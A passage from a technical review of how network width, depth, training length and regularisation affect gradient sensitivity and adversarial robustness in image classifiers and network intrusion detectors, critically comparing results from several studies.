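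One set of experiments used CIFAR-10 and convolutional networks whose four convolutional layers had w, 2w, 4w and 8w channels, with w from 5 to 60. For one random seed, the lower estimates were:

| w | Parameters | Largest gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The number of parameters passes the number of training images, 50,000, between w = 11 and w = 12. This is roughly the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training examples. Below it, the network does not fit every example and can stay fairly smooth. Near it, very few weight settings fit the data, and the function has to bend sharply to pass through every point. Wider networks can fit the data with many different functions, and training tends to find smoother ones. Test loss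 often follows the same curve, and researchers call its second fall double descent.

All three measures also rose up to the threshold and then fell on CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 classes. Khromov and Singh report a similar pattern for small vision transformers and for networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 131,072 units, which were trained on MNIST1D, a dataset with 4,000 training signals of 40 values each. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found that both the lower and the upper estimate peaked near the threshold in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and in residual networks on CIFAR-10. The lower estimate followed the same pattern on validation images and random inputs. The distance that the weights moved during training also showed double descent, which fits Novak and colleagues' conjecture about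 extreme weights.

Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. At every level of label noise, sensitivity rose and then fell as networks got wider, and more noise shifted the peak to wider networks. At a fixed width, sensitivity rose with the amount of noise until the network could no longer memorise the labels, and then fell.

The threshold helps to reconcile earlier results. Von Berg and colleagues' narrowest CIFAR-10 networks had over 390,000 weights, so the increase in class stability with width occurred past the threshold, where the curve falls. The threshold may also explain the rise and fall in Zhu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, since the number of parameters equals the number of training images at about 76 units per layer in two-layer networks and about 50 in ten-layer networks. Zhu and colleagues' formula instead predicts a peak at much greater widths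 for deeper networks.

The effect of width also depends on the loss function. For the MNIST1D networks, Khromov and Singh put the theoretical threshold at 80 hidden units under cross-entropy but 800 under squared error, because squared error requires the network to fit ten numbers per example. If sensitivity peaks at these thresholds, increasing the width from 100 to 700 units would reduce sensitivity under cross-entropy but increase it under squared error.

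### Why the estimates differ

For a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet, the upper estimate was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower one. The upper estimate was already around 10²⁷ before training. As in random networks, the error in the product of norms compounds with depth.

Khromov and Singh give several reasons to trust the lower estimate more. In a problem with two input dimensions and 45 training points, they searched the whole input region and found a steepest slope of 144, against a lower estimate of 136 and an upper estimate of 389. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients and averaged them in pairs. Gradients at these averaged images were larger than at ordinary images, but less than twice as large.

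These checks don't rule out much steeper slopes elsewhere. A two-dimensional input space is easy to search, but an ImageNet input has 150,528 dimensions. Khromov and Singh also measured gradients at CIFAR-10 images perturbed with PGD, and at every width the largest was within 6% of the largest at the original images. But PGD normally maximises the loss rather than the slope, and at three of the six widths it lowered the largest gradient. The lower estimate is therefore a good guide to sensitivity near the data but not to the global Lipschitz constant.

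The upper estimate can also give the wrong trend. It began to rise again in the widest MNIST1D networks, possibly because of their initial weights. With only 40 inputs, the norm of the first weight matrix at initialisation grows with the square root of the width, and the product of norms grows with it, even though the gradient of a random network does not.

### Depth and attacks on intrusion detectors

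An intrusion detector classifies network traffic as harmless or malicious. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained detectors with one to five hidden layers on a standard traffic dataset with 78 input features, and networks with the same hidden layers on MNIST. They attacked both with FGSM. The table shows the detectors' recall (the share of malicious traffic they caught) and the MNIST networks' accuracy at ε = 0.1. The weight counts exclude biases.

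| Hidden layers | Detector weights | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | MNIST weights | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,056 | 100% | 70% | 50,816 | 88% | 35% |
| 2 | 13,312 | 100% | 53% | 59,648 | 89% | 43% |
| 3 | 29,696 | 99.9% | 29% | 76,032 | 87% | 48% |
| 4 | 144,384 | 100% | 33% | 190,720 | 91% | 50% |
| 5 | 152,512 | 99.9% | 0% | 198,272 | 90% | 45% |

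The deepest detector missed all the malicious traffic but was 80% accurate because most of the traffic was harmless, so recall is a much better measure of this failure than accuracy.

elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that depth makes detectors more vulnerable but has little effect on images. They attribute the difference to the larger input dimension of MNIST, which they think makes even shallow networks vulnerable. The table suggests a simpler explanation. The layers added to the deeper networks were mostly wider than the first, so the largest detector had 30 times as many weights as the smallest, while the largest MNIST network had only four times as many. Depth, width and parameter count all changed together, and by different amounts on the two datasets.

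The attacks weren't equally strong either. The traffic features had a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.3 for MNIST pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. If the MNIST networks used that scale, ε = 0.1 was about three times larger relative to the spread of the data for MNIST than for traffic.

The detectors had nearly the same clean accuracy. The MNIST networks scored only 87% to 91%, far below the 99.2% that Mądry and colleagues reached, so these networks were probably undertrained. elShehaby and Matrawy don't report how long they trained the networks or how much the results varied between random seeds.

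FGSM is also too weak to establish that any of these networks is robust. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used an evolutionary search to find a CIFAR-10 architecture that resists FGSM without adversarial training. After ordinary training, 48% of the correctly classified images stayed correct under FGSM with ε = 8/255, but only 0.13% did under PGD with 20 steps. The difference of 15 percentage points under FGSM between one and four hidden layers on MNIST could therefore disappear under a stronger attack.

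In a larger study, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors on a corrected version of the traffic data. They attacked with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start. The average share of successful attacks rose with depth under all three, so the earlier result on detectors can't be due only to its one-step attack. Clean accuracy was above 99.5% in all the baseline networks, so differences in accuracy can't explain the trend. But the widths again varied with depth and, as in von Berg and colleagues' MNIST experiments, networks with similar accuracy can still differ in training.

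elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a detector with one hidden layer, ReLU activations and about 30 features. At ε = 0.5, fewer than 30% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with more than half for deeper, adversarially trained networks that used all 123 features. Since the number of features also affects vulnerability, this comparison doesn't isolate depth.

### What an experimenter has to hold fixed

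Khromov and Singh's depth experiment shows how much **training time** matters. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, so only the depth changed. They then fitted a power law to each measure, starting from two hidden layers. The fits imply the following changes between two and five layers:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm | 10 times smaller | 6 times larger |
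| Average gradient norm | 13 times smaller | 3 times larger |
| Product of layer norms | 1.3 times larger | 21 times larger |

The deeper networks look more robust than the shallower ones before training but less robust after it. Their apparent robustness before training probably comes from small starting weights. PyTorch's default initialisation, which was used in these experiments, gives the weights a third of the LeCun variance, which would shrink the gradient by a factor of about 15 over three extra layers. An experimenter who stopped training early enough could therefore report that depth reduces sensitivity.

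This is also a problem when choosing an architecture by testing untrained networks. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that sensitivity predicts test loss in fully connected and convolutional networks even before training. Measuring sensitivity before training may therefore help in choosing an accurate network, but in the MNIST1D experiment it would have ranked the depths in the wrong order for sensitivity after training.

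Training time can also distort comparisons of width. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Khromov and Singh stopped training each network when the gradient of its training loss became small, after at least 500 and at most 5,000 epochs. For w = 20, the largest gradient norm grew late in training roughly as the number of epochs to the power 0.29. At that rate, training ten times longer would about double the norm. A doubling is more than the difference between w = 20 and w = 40 but much less than the sevenfold fall between w = 10 and w = 40, so the main trend probably holds.

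Khromov and Singh used the same learning rate at every width to make the comparison fair, but at the start of training, a step at that rate changes the scores of a wider network more. Under He initialisation with one hidden layer, the squared length of the hidden vector is about (m/d)‖x‖², where m is the width and d the number of inputs. A gradient step on the output weights changes the score in proportion to this squared length. One early step changes the scores of a network with 131,072 units about 8,000 times as much as those of a network with 16. Tuning the learning rate at each width and stopping at the same training loss would be fairer.

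Networks with equal training loss can still differ in output scale, so some of the increase in gradients with depth after training may simply reflect larger scores. Dividing each gradient by the gap between the two highest scores would remove this effect.

**Normalisation layers** especially complicate experiments on initialisation. Doubling the weights just before a batch normalisation layer barely changes the output, but it halves the gradient with respect to those weights. Because the weights are also twice as large, each step of plain gradient descent changes them by only a quarter as much relative to their size. An experiment that varies the starting variance therefore mostly tests the effect of the learning rate. Galloway and colleagues found that batch normalisation can itself reduce robustness, so its use also has to stay the same in experiments that vary width or depth.

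**Gradients too small for an attack to use** can make a network look robust when it isn't. In a detector with one output, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of malicious traffic to exactly 1 once the score exceeds about 17. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

Something similar may have affected the 2026 detectors. In the deepest networks, attacks had a high average success rate, but the median drop in the probability of the correct class was small. The attacks therefore hardly affected at least half of the inputs, perhaps because their gradients were too small. If so, the deep detectors are even more vulnerable than the results suggest. elShehaby and Matrawy interpret the small drop as confident misclassification, but a confident mistake would produce a large drop.

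They also attribute the advantage of ReLU over other activations to gradient masking, where zero gradients prevent the attack from finding a perturbation that would succeed. An inactive ReLU has a zero gradient because very small changes in its input don't affect its output, so masking can only matter for perturbations large enough to switch units on. If masking is responsible, the ReLU detectors are less robust than they appear. Attacking the score instead of the loss would avoid the rounding problem, and the gradient-free Square Attack would test for both rounding and masking.

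## Width in adversarial training

Under ordinary training, sensitivity falls once a network is wider than it needs to be to fit its training images. Adversarial training is harder because the network must give the right answer at every point within the attack radius of each image. Whether extra width helps in this case depends on how strongly training penalises changed predictions, and on how much data and computing time are available.

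### The capacity rule of thumb

Practitioners commonly assume that robust training needs a larger network than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues illustrated why with points of two classes that a straight line can separate. If each point is replaced with the square of all its allowed ℓ∞ perturbations, the line may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend around their corners. A network that can represent only simple boundaries may therefore classify the original points correctly but misclassify some of their perturbations.

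Mądry and colleagues varied width in their experiments, though they wrote about "capacity". On MNIST, they started with 2 and 4 filters in two convolutional layers and 64 units in a fully connected layer, then kept doubling all three numbers without adding layers. When they trained against PGD, the adversarial loss fell as the networks grew wider. The jump in robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters, which Bubeck and Sellke compared with the law of robustness, came at about four times the starting width. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues widened a residual network by a factor of 10. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

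A lower adversarial loss could come from more stable predictions or from more accurate ones.

### Three widths with the same λ

Wu and colleagues distinguished between these two possibilities by tracking the clean loss and the robustness penalty during training. They used TRADES with λ = 6, the value its inventors had recommended after tuning it on a smaller network. A WideResNet-34 with a widening factor of 10 had a lower clean loss but a higher robustness penalty than one with a factor of 1.

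The main experiments used WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10, which give roughly 0.5, 12 and 46 million parameters. Each network trained for 100 epochs, and each setting was repeated three times. The table gives the average percentage of test images at λ = 6. The last column is the stable fraction minus robust accuracy.

| Widening factor | Clean accuracy | Stable fraction | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
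|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 | 13.1 |

As the width factor increased from 1 to 10, the share of images whose predictions stayed the same under attack fell by 2.1 points. However, many of the narrow network's stable predictions were wrong, and the share of images with stable but wrong predictions fell by 8.5 points. Robust accuracy therefore rose by 6.4 points.

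Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to a local Lipschitz constant that grows with width. Their lemma for lazy training doesn't establish this. They did measure larger loss gradients in wider networks during adversarial training, but differences in the scale of the scores could also produce these.

The table suggests a simpler explanation. In the narrow network, 91% of the misclassified images were stable, compared with 63% of the correctly classified ones, although one would expect a network's mistakes to lie closer to its decision boundary. The attack is the likely cause, because standard PGD raises the loss for the correct label, which mostly reinforces the mistake when the network already gets an image wrong. If Wu and colleagues used this attack to measure stability, as their description suggests, nearly every mistake counted as stable.

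A more accurate network then has a lower stable fraction simply because it makes fewer mistakes. If the narrow network's two rates stayed at 91% and 63% while its clean accuracy rose to 84.9%, its stable fraction would fall to 66.9%, slightly below the 67.3% measured in the widest network. Higher clean accuracy could therefore explain the whole decline at λ = 6.

This doesn't account for all of the results. With the ordinary min-max objective (λ = 1 in the general formula), the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from 62% at factor 1 to 59% at factor 10. But this share is calculated over different images for each network, and those that only the wide network classifies correctly are probably harder to defend.

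There is also no good evidence that robust accuracy falls as the width factor increases from 5 to 10. The drop from 54.5% to 54.2% is smaller than the variation between runs of the widest network. Wu and colleagues also tested both networks with FAB, Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. At λ = 6, the wider network was more robust under all three attacks, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

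### Choosing λ for each width

Using the same λ at every width does not produce the same balance between clean accuracy and stability. Wu and colleagues repeated the TRADES experiment with six values of λ from 6 to 21. The best setting for each width gave these results:

| Widening factor | Best λ | Clean accuracy | Stable fraction | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
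| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

All three networks have almost the same stable fraction, but the wider ones are more accurate, so width improves the trade-off between accuracy and stability. At a fixed λ, widening the network raises clean accuracy, and a larger λ trades some of that gain for stability.

Increasing the width factor from 1 to 5 adds 7.6 points of robust accuracy, while increasing it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.8 points and roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

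For the widest network, raising λ from 6 to 18 improved accuracy under PGD by 2.25 points. In the comparison of attacks, the same change gained 1.4 points under FAB and only 0.6 under Carlini–Wagner, so PGD probably overstates the benefit. The exact value of λ also matters less than the table suggests, since at factor 5 every λ from 9 to 21 gave a robust accuracy within 0.3 points of the best.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in other settings. With the min-max objective, the best values of λ for the three widths were 1.25, 1.75 and 2. Since 2 was the largest value tested, the widest network might have benefited from a still larger one. On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's accuracy under PGD from 30.5% to 33.0%. In DenseNets, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, the widest network gained only 0.3 points from a larger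 λ.

The best λ depends on the training method as well as the width, so it can't be chosen from width alone. Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images during training. With this method, the same WideResNet-34-10 did best at λ = 12, and λ = 18 was worse than the default of 6.

### Width-adjusted regularisation

Tuning λ on a wide network is expensive, because every value requires a full run of adversarial training. Wu and colleagues propose adjusting it automatically during a single run. Their method, width-adjusted regularisation, assumes that the best ratio of clean loss to robustness penalty is about the same at every width. It has four steps:

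1. Tune λ by hand on a thin network. Record the ratio ζ of the clean loss to the penalty when training converges.
2. Start training the wide network with λ = 0. For each batch, attack the images and compute the clean loss $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ and the penalty $\ell_{\text{rob}}$.
3. Update λ according to how far the current ratio is from ζ:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(\lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\left(\zeta - \frac{\ell_{\text{clean}}}{\ell_{\text{rob}}}\right),\, 0\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

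4. Update the weights to reduce $\ell_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_t\,\ell_{\text{rob}}$, then move on to the next batch.

In the paper's example, the thin network had a widening factor of 0.5, a best λ of 6 and a ratio of clean loss to penalty of 30. Suppose a wide network has a clean loss of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.02 on some batch. Its ratio is 25, which is below 30, so λ rises by 0.5. λ keeps rising until the penalty is down to a thirtieth of the clean loss, and falls again if the penalty becomes smaller than that. A wide network ends up with a larger λ because it tends to have a low clean loss and a high penalty.

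| Widening factor | Final λ | Best λ by hand | Robust accuracy, automatic | Robust accuracy, by hand | GPU hours, automatic | GPU hours, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 9 | 48.06% | 48.01% | 30 | 72 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 12 | 55.62% | 55.61% | 38 | 120 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 18 | 56.46% | 56.43% | 50 | 192 |

The automatic totals include 18 hours for tuning the thin network. For the widest network, the method matches manual tuning in about a quarter of the time. The saving is useful, but the match is only weak evidence that the best ratio stays constant, since many values of λ would have done nearly as well.

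Under AutoAttack, the automatically tuned WideResNet-34-10 reached 54.7% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Some of this gain may not come from λ, because Wu and colleagues took the TRADES figure from the AutoAttack leaderboard and had also changed the learning-rate schedule to reduce overfitting.

### A model in which extra width hurts

Theory can describe adversarial training exactly in one simple case, where extra width often reduces robustness. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies a two-layer random-features model with N hidden units. Training changes only the N output weights, so N is both the width and the number of trained parameters.

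The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the labels follow a linear rule with noise:

$$y = \beta\cdot x + \xi, \qquad \|\beta\|_2 = 1, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0,\tau^2).$$

The attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. Hassani and Javanmard train the model on the worst-case squared error and measure the same error on new inputs:

$$\mathbb E\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(y-f(x+\delta)\big)^2\right].$$

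The width N, the number of training examples n and the dimension d all go to infinity in fixed proportions.

As with fully random networks, the model is nearly linear over the attacker's step when d is large, so the largest possible error is close to

$$|y-f(x)| + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2.$$

The gradient norm is almost the same at nearly every input, so Hassani and Javanmard replace it with a single quantity that depends only on the output weights. They then replace the hidden units' outputs with Gaussian variables that have the same correlations. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes reduces the training problem to an optimisation over five numbers, which a computer can solve quickly. Simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 examples closely match the result.

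With three examples per dimension and almost no attack, the test error shows double descent. It peaks when N = n, then falls, and is lowest at infinite width. If the labels have no noise and the attack size ε is small but not negligible, up to 0.5, the lowest error instead occurs at a finite width somewhat above n, and wider models do worse. When ε is 1 or more, the error rises to a peak at some width above n and then declines, but it never falls back to the error of a model that always outputs zero. More data can increase the advantage of narrow models. In some settings with 100 or more examples per dimension, an attack of size 0.1 is enough to make the error rise over the whole range of widths.

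The results for strong attacks are less surprising than they sound. A step of length 1 can change β·x by 1, which is also its typical size. Suppose there is no noise and the model already knows β, so it only has to choose a factor c between 0 and 1 and predict cβ·x. Its error at ε = 1 is

$$(1-c)^2 + 2c(1-c)\sqrt{2/\pi} + c^2,$$

which is lowest at c = 1/2, where it equals 0.90. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Hardly anything can be learned robustly at this radius, so a trained model can easily do worse than zero. At ε = 0.1, the same predictor with c = 1 has an error of only 0.01, so the results for weak attacks are more informative about width.

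Hassani and Javanmard also question whether the law of robustness is a reason to prefer large models. A robust model doesn't have to fit the noise in its training data, and a smaller model that has some training error can be smooth too.

Their result may not carry over to deep image networks. The true function is linear, so a robust predictor can be just as simple as an ordinary one, and the reason Mądry and colleagues gave for needing more capacity doesn't apply. The hidden units can't adapt to the data, so adding more only supplies more random features. The analysis also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the adversarial loss, without early stopping, weight decay or any adjustment of λ, which are the usual remedies when a large model overfits.

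Hassani and Javanmard regard the experiments by Wu and colleagues as consistent with their theory. The stable fraction did fall with width when λ was fixed, but robust accuracy rose with width when λ was tuned, and robust accuracy is closer to the error in Hassani and Javanmard's theorem.

### Width, data and training length

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen a great deal since these experiments, but not mainly because of width. Wu and colleagues credit Gowal and colleagues (2020) with improving it through practical techniques such as averaging the weights during training. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard rose from 44% to 71% over six years. The leading models were often very large, but the paper's analysis suggests that more computing power improves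 adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

Large networks need a lot of data for adversarial training, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers now add millions of synthetic images from diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. For images of a given quality, they describe the adversarial loss as

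$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where N is now the total number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Better synthetic images lower B and E. The best way to spend more computing power on high-quality data is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

This formula combines width and depth into N and has no separate term for width, although some of the eight networks differ only in width, such as those with 82 layers and widening factors of 4, 12 and 16. Bartoldson and colleagues also used the same TRADES weight, 5, for every network. If wider networks need a larger weight, as Wu and colleagues found, the fit may underestimate what the largest networks could achieve.

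The formula still explains how a network can be too wide. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of training images, D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger network has to train on fewer images. The previous record holder, WideResNet-70-16, had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train WideResNet-82-8, which has half the widening factor and 79 million parameters, and reached 71.6%. The narrower network did better because it could train on more images, though it also had 12 more layers and used better synthetic data.

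Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, allow a clearer comparison between the effects of model size and training length. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two standard models, ViT-B and ViT-L, with 50 million synthetic images. ViT-L is both wider and deeper than ViT-B. The table compares their results with those from the WideResNets.

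| What changed | Before | After | AutoAttack accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width only | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-28-20 | 60.0% → 61.8% | Wu and colleagues |
| Width and depth | ViT-B, 2,000 epochs | ViT-L, 2,000 epochs | 71.3% → 72.2% | Wu, Song and colleagues |
| Training length only | ViT-B, 2,000 epochs | ViT-B, 6,000 epochs | 71.3% → 72.5% | Wu, Song and colleagues |
| Model size and training length | ViT-B, 2,000 epochs | ViT-L, 10,000 epochs | 71.3% → 75.0% | Wu, Song and colleagues |
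| Half the width, more data, same compute | WideResNet-70-16 | WideResNet-82-8 | 70.7% → 71.6% | Bartoldson and colleagues |

Only the first row isolates the effect of width. Both networks in that row used width-adjusted regularisation and 500,000 additional unlabelled images. Doubling the width gained 1.8 points and increased the number of parameters about fourfold.

For the transformers, training for longer was at least as good a use of computing power as choosing a larger model. Each training step of ViT-L took about 3.3 times as long as one of ViT-B. Switching to ViT-L therefore took slightly longer than training ViT-B for three times as many epochs, and it produced a smaller gain.

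Data had a much larger effect than any of these changes. Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% with 90% synthetic images. A wide network may therefore do poorly in adversarial training because it has too little data.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across a broad mix of vision models, the average attack success rate falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The "attacks" in this average include random perturbations, geometric masks and ordinary image corruptions, none of which search for the worst perturbation within a fixed radius. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so the trend can't be attributed to width.

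### The best results so far

The highest AutoAttack accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 appears to be 75.28%, from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They started with an adversarially trained network that scored 73.71%. That is the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 with about 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples.

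The last 1.6 points came from a change made after training that left the width and weights unchanged. Before each activation function, Amini and colleagues insert an operation that replaces values close to a channel's average with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit but that contribute little to clean accuracy. It also makes the gradient zero for those values, so gradient masking may inflate the reported figure. AutoAttack's Square Attack reduces this risk.

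Without any such operation, the best result is the 74.97% that Wu, Song and colleagues obtained with ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters. The two leading models are both very large, but they differ in architecture and training schedule, and neither result shows what width alone contributed.

Larger networks probably can't close the remaining gap. The formula fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited high-quality data. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. On average, they recognised the original class in about 64% of them. Some of the images no longer looked like their original class, and a few clearly resembled another one. If people are assumed to recognise all the test images that the network got right, human accuracy is about 90%, close to the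 predicted limit. Three people from the same team are a small sample, but the study suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the test itself.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares adversarially trained classifiers built from the Pythia language models by their total number of parameters, so it doesn't separate width from total size either.

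## Depth and the placement of layers in adversarial training

Wider networks did better in adversarial training mainly because they classified more clean images correctly. Extra depth could help in the same way. But most image networks process a picture in stages, each at a lower resolution than the last, so a designer also has to choose which stage gets the extra layers.

### Very deep networks on ImageNet

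Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, made the early case for depth. They trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers only on attacked ImageNet images. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. In testing, the attack ran for 2,000 steps.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
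|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 68% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 69% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 68% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 69% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 69% |

Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy in adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy when they trained on clean images. They conclude that networks usually considered deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

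The last column shows that depth had much the same effect as width. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack hardly changed, so about 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained between 152 and 638 layers came from higher clean accuracy. The experiment included no wider networks of equal size, so it doesn't show that depth is the best way to enlarge a network.

Other training choices mattered at least as much as depth. In the 152-layer network, fixing the statistics that batch normalisation uses during the last ten epochs added 3.0 points, a larger gain than doubling the depth gave. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, instead of attacked images alone, cut robust accuracy from 39.2% to 20.9%. Xie and Yuille attribute this drop to batch normalisation, which rescales both kinds of image with the same statistics although their activations differ.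 Keeping separate statistics for each kind brought robust accuracy back to 38.3%. A ten-step attack would have hidden the drop. Under that attack, the network trained on the mixture looked more robust than the one trained only on attacked images, at 56.2% against 52.5%.

### Where to put the blocks

Huang and colleagues, whose bound on the Lipschitz constant multiplies the layers' norms, also ran the most detailed experiment on the placement of layers. They started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks, with two convolutional layers in each block. The side length of the feature maps halves from one stage to the next. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 configurations on CIFAR-10 with the min-max objective. They measured accuracy under 20-step PGD at the usual radius of 8/255.

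The standard network, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It reached about 54% robust accuracy with 22 million parameters, while the standard network reached about 52% with 46 million. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million. Among networks of about 20 million parameters, the arrangement of the blocks changed robust accuracy by around 6 percentage points.

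The best of 125 results on one test set is partly due to luck, so the general pattern is more informative than which network ranked first. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. If the depth of that stage made no difference, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness, while removing them from the last stage increased it.

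The best network has fewer parameters than the standard one, but it needs about 14% more computation because it has 17 blocks instead of 15. A block in the last stage has 7.4 million weights and a block in the first stage has 0.46 million, but both need the same number of multiplications because the first-stage block applies its filters at 16 times as many positions. The best network's advantage could come from the smaller last stage, from the extra layers at high resolution, or from both.

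The width experiment separates these explanations better. Huang and colleagues kept five blocks in every stage and reduced the widening factor of the last stage from 10 to 4, which cut its channels from 640 to 256. The resulting network had 17 million parameters and reached about 55% robust accuracy with about 28% less computation than the standard network, so its gain can't come from extra parameters or computation.

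The last stage can also become too small. A widening factor of 2 gave less robustness than a factor of 4, and removing the stage left the network 2 points below the standard one. Huang and colleagues tried all 25 combinations of their five best depth and five best width settings. None was more robust than the network with only its last stage narrowed.

### Larger versions of the narrowed network

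They then multiplied all three widening factors by the same number:

| Widening factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Robust accuracy rises with each increase in width, but only by 1.3 points from the second row to the last, while the number of parameters grows sixteenfold. Huang and colleagues write that more parameters do not necessarily make a network more robust. Their results support this for parameters added to the last stage, but not for a network that grows in these proportions. As in the ImageNet experiment, the gain comes from clean accuracy, since robust accuracy is 63% to 64% of clean accuracy in every row.

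PGD can overstate such gains, so the AutoAttack results are more reliable. The next table compares the largest network above with WideResNet-34-12 (66 million parameters) on CIFAR-10. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. Robust self-training uses 500,000 additional images.

| Training method | WideResNet-34-12 | Factors 20, 20, 8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
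| Min-max objective | 49.2% | 50.0% | 0.9 |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 53.5% | 1.6 |
| MART | 51.2% | 52.5% | 1.3 |
| Robust self-training | 61.0% | 61.6% | 0.6 |

The average gain is about one point. Under PGD, the gain with the min-max objective was 2.3 points instead of 0.9.

These networks have matching parameter counts, but the reshaped one needs about twice as many multiplications because it puts more of its channels in the early stages, where each weight acts at more positions. A fairer comparison is with the WideResNet-34-15 of Wu and colleagues, which reached 60.7% with the same amount of additional data and a regularisation weight chosen for its width. The reshaped network is 0.9 points more robust but needs about 28% more computation, which may explain part of the gain.

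Narrowing the last stage also helped smaller networks without adding computation. Huang and colleagues applied the rule to a VGG-11 (a plain convolutional network), a DenseNet-121 and a network found by automated search. All three ended up with fewer parameters and gained 0.2 to 0.8 points under AutoAttack. However, the paper lists the same AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner figures for the modified DenseNet-121 as for the modified network found by search, so one set may be a copying error. On ImageNet, reshaping a ResNet-50 without changing its size raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 30.5% to 31.1%.

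### Does a smaller Lipschitz constant explain the gain?

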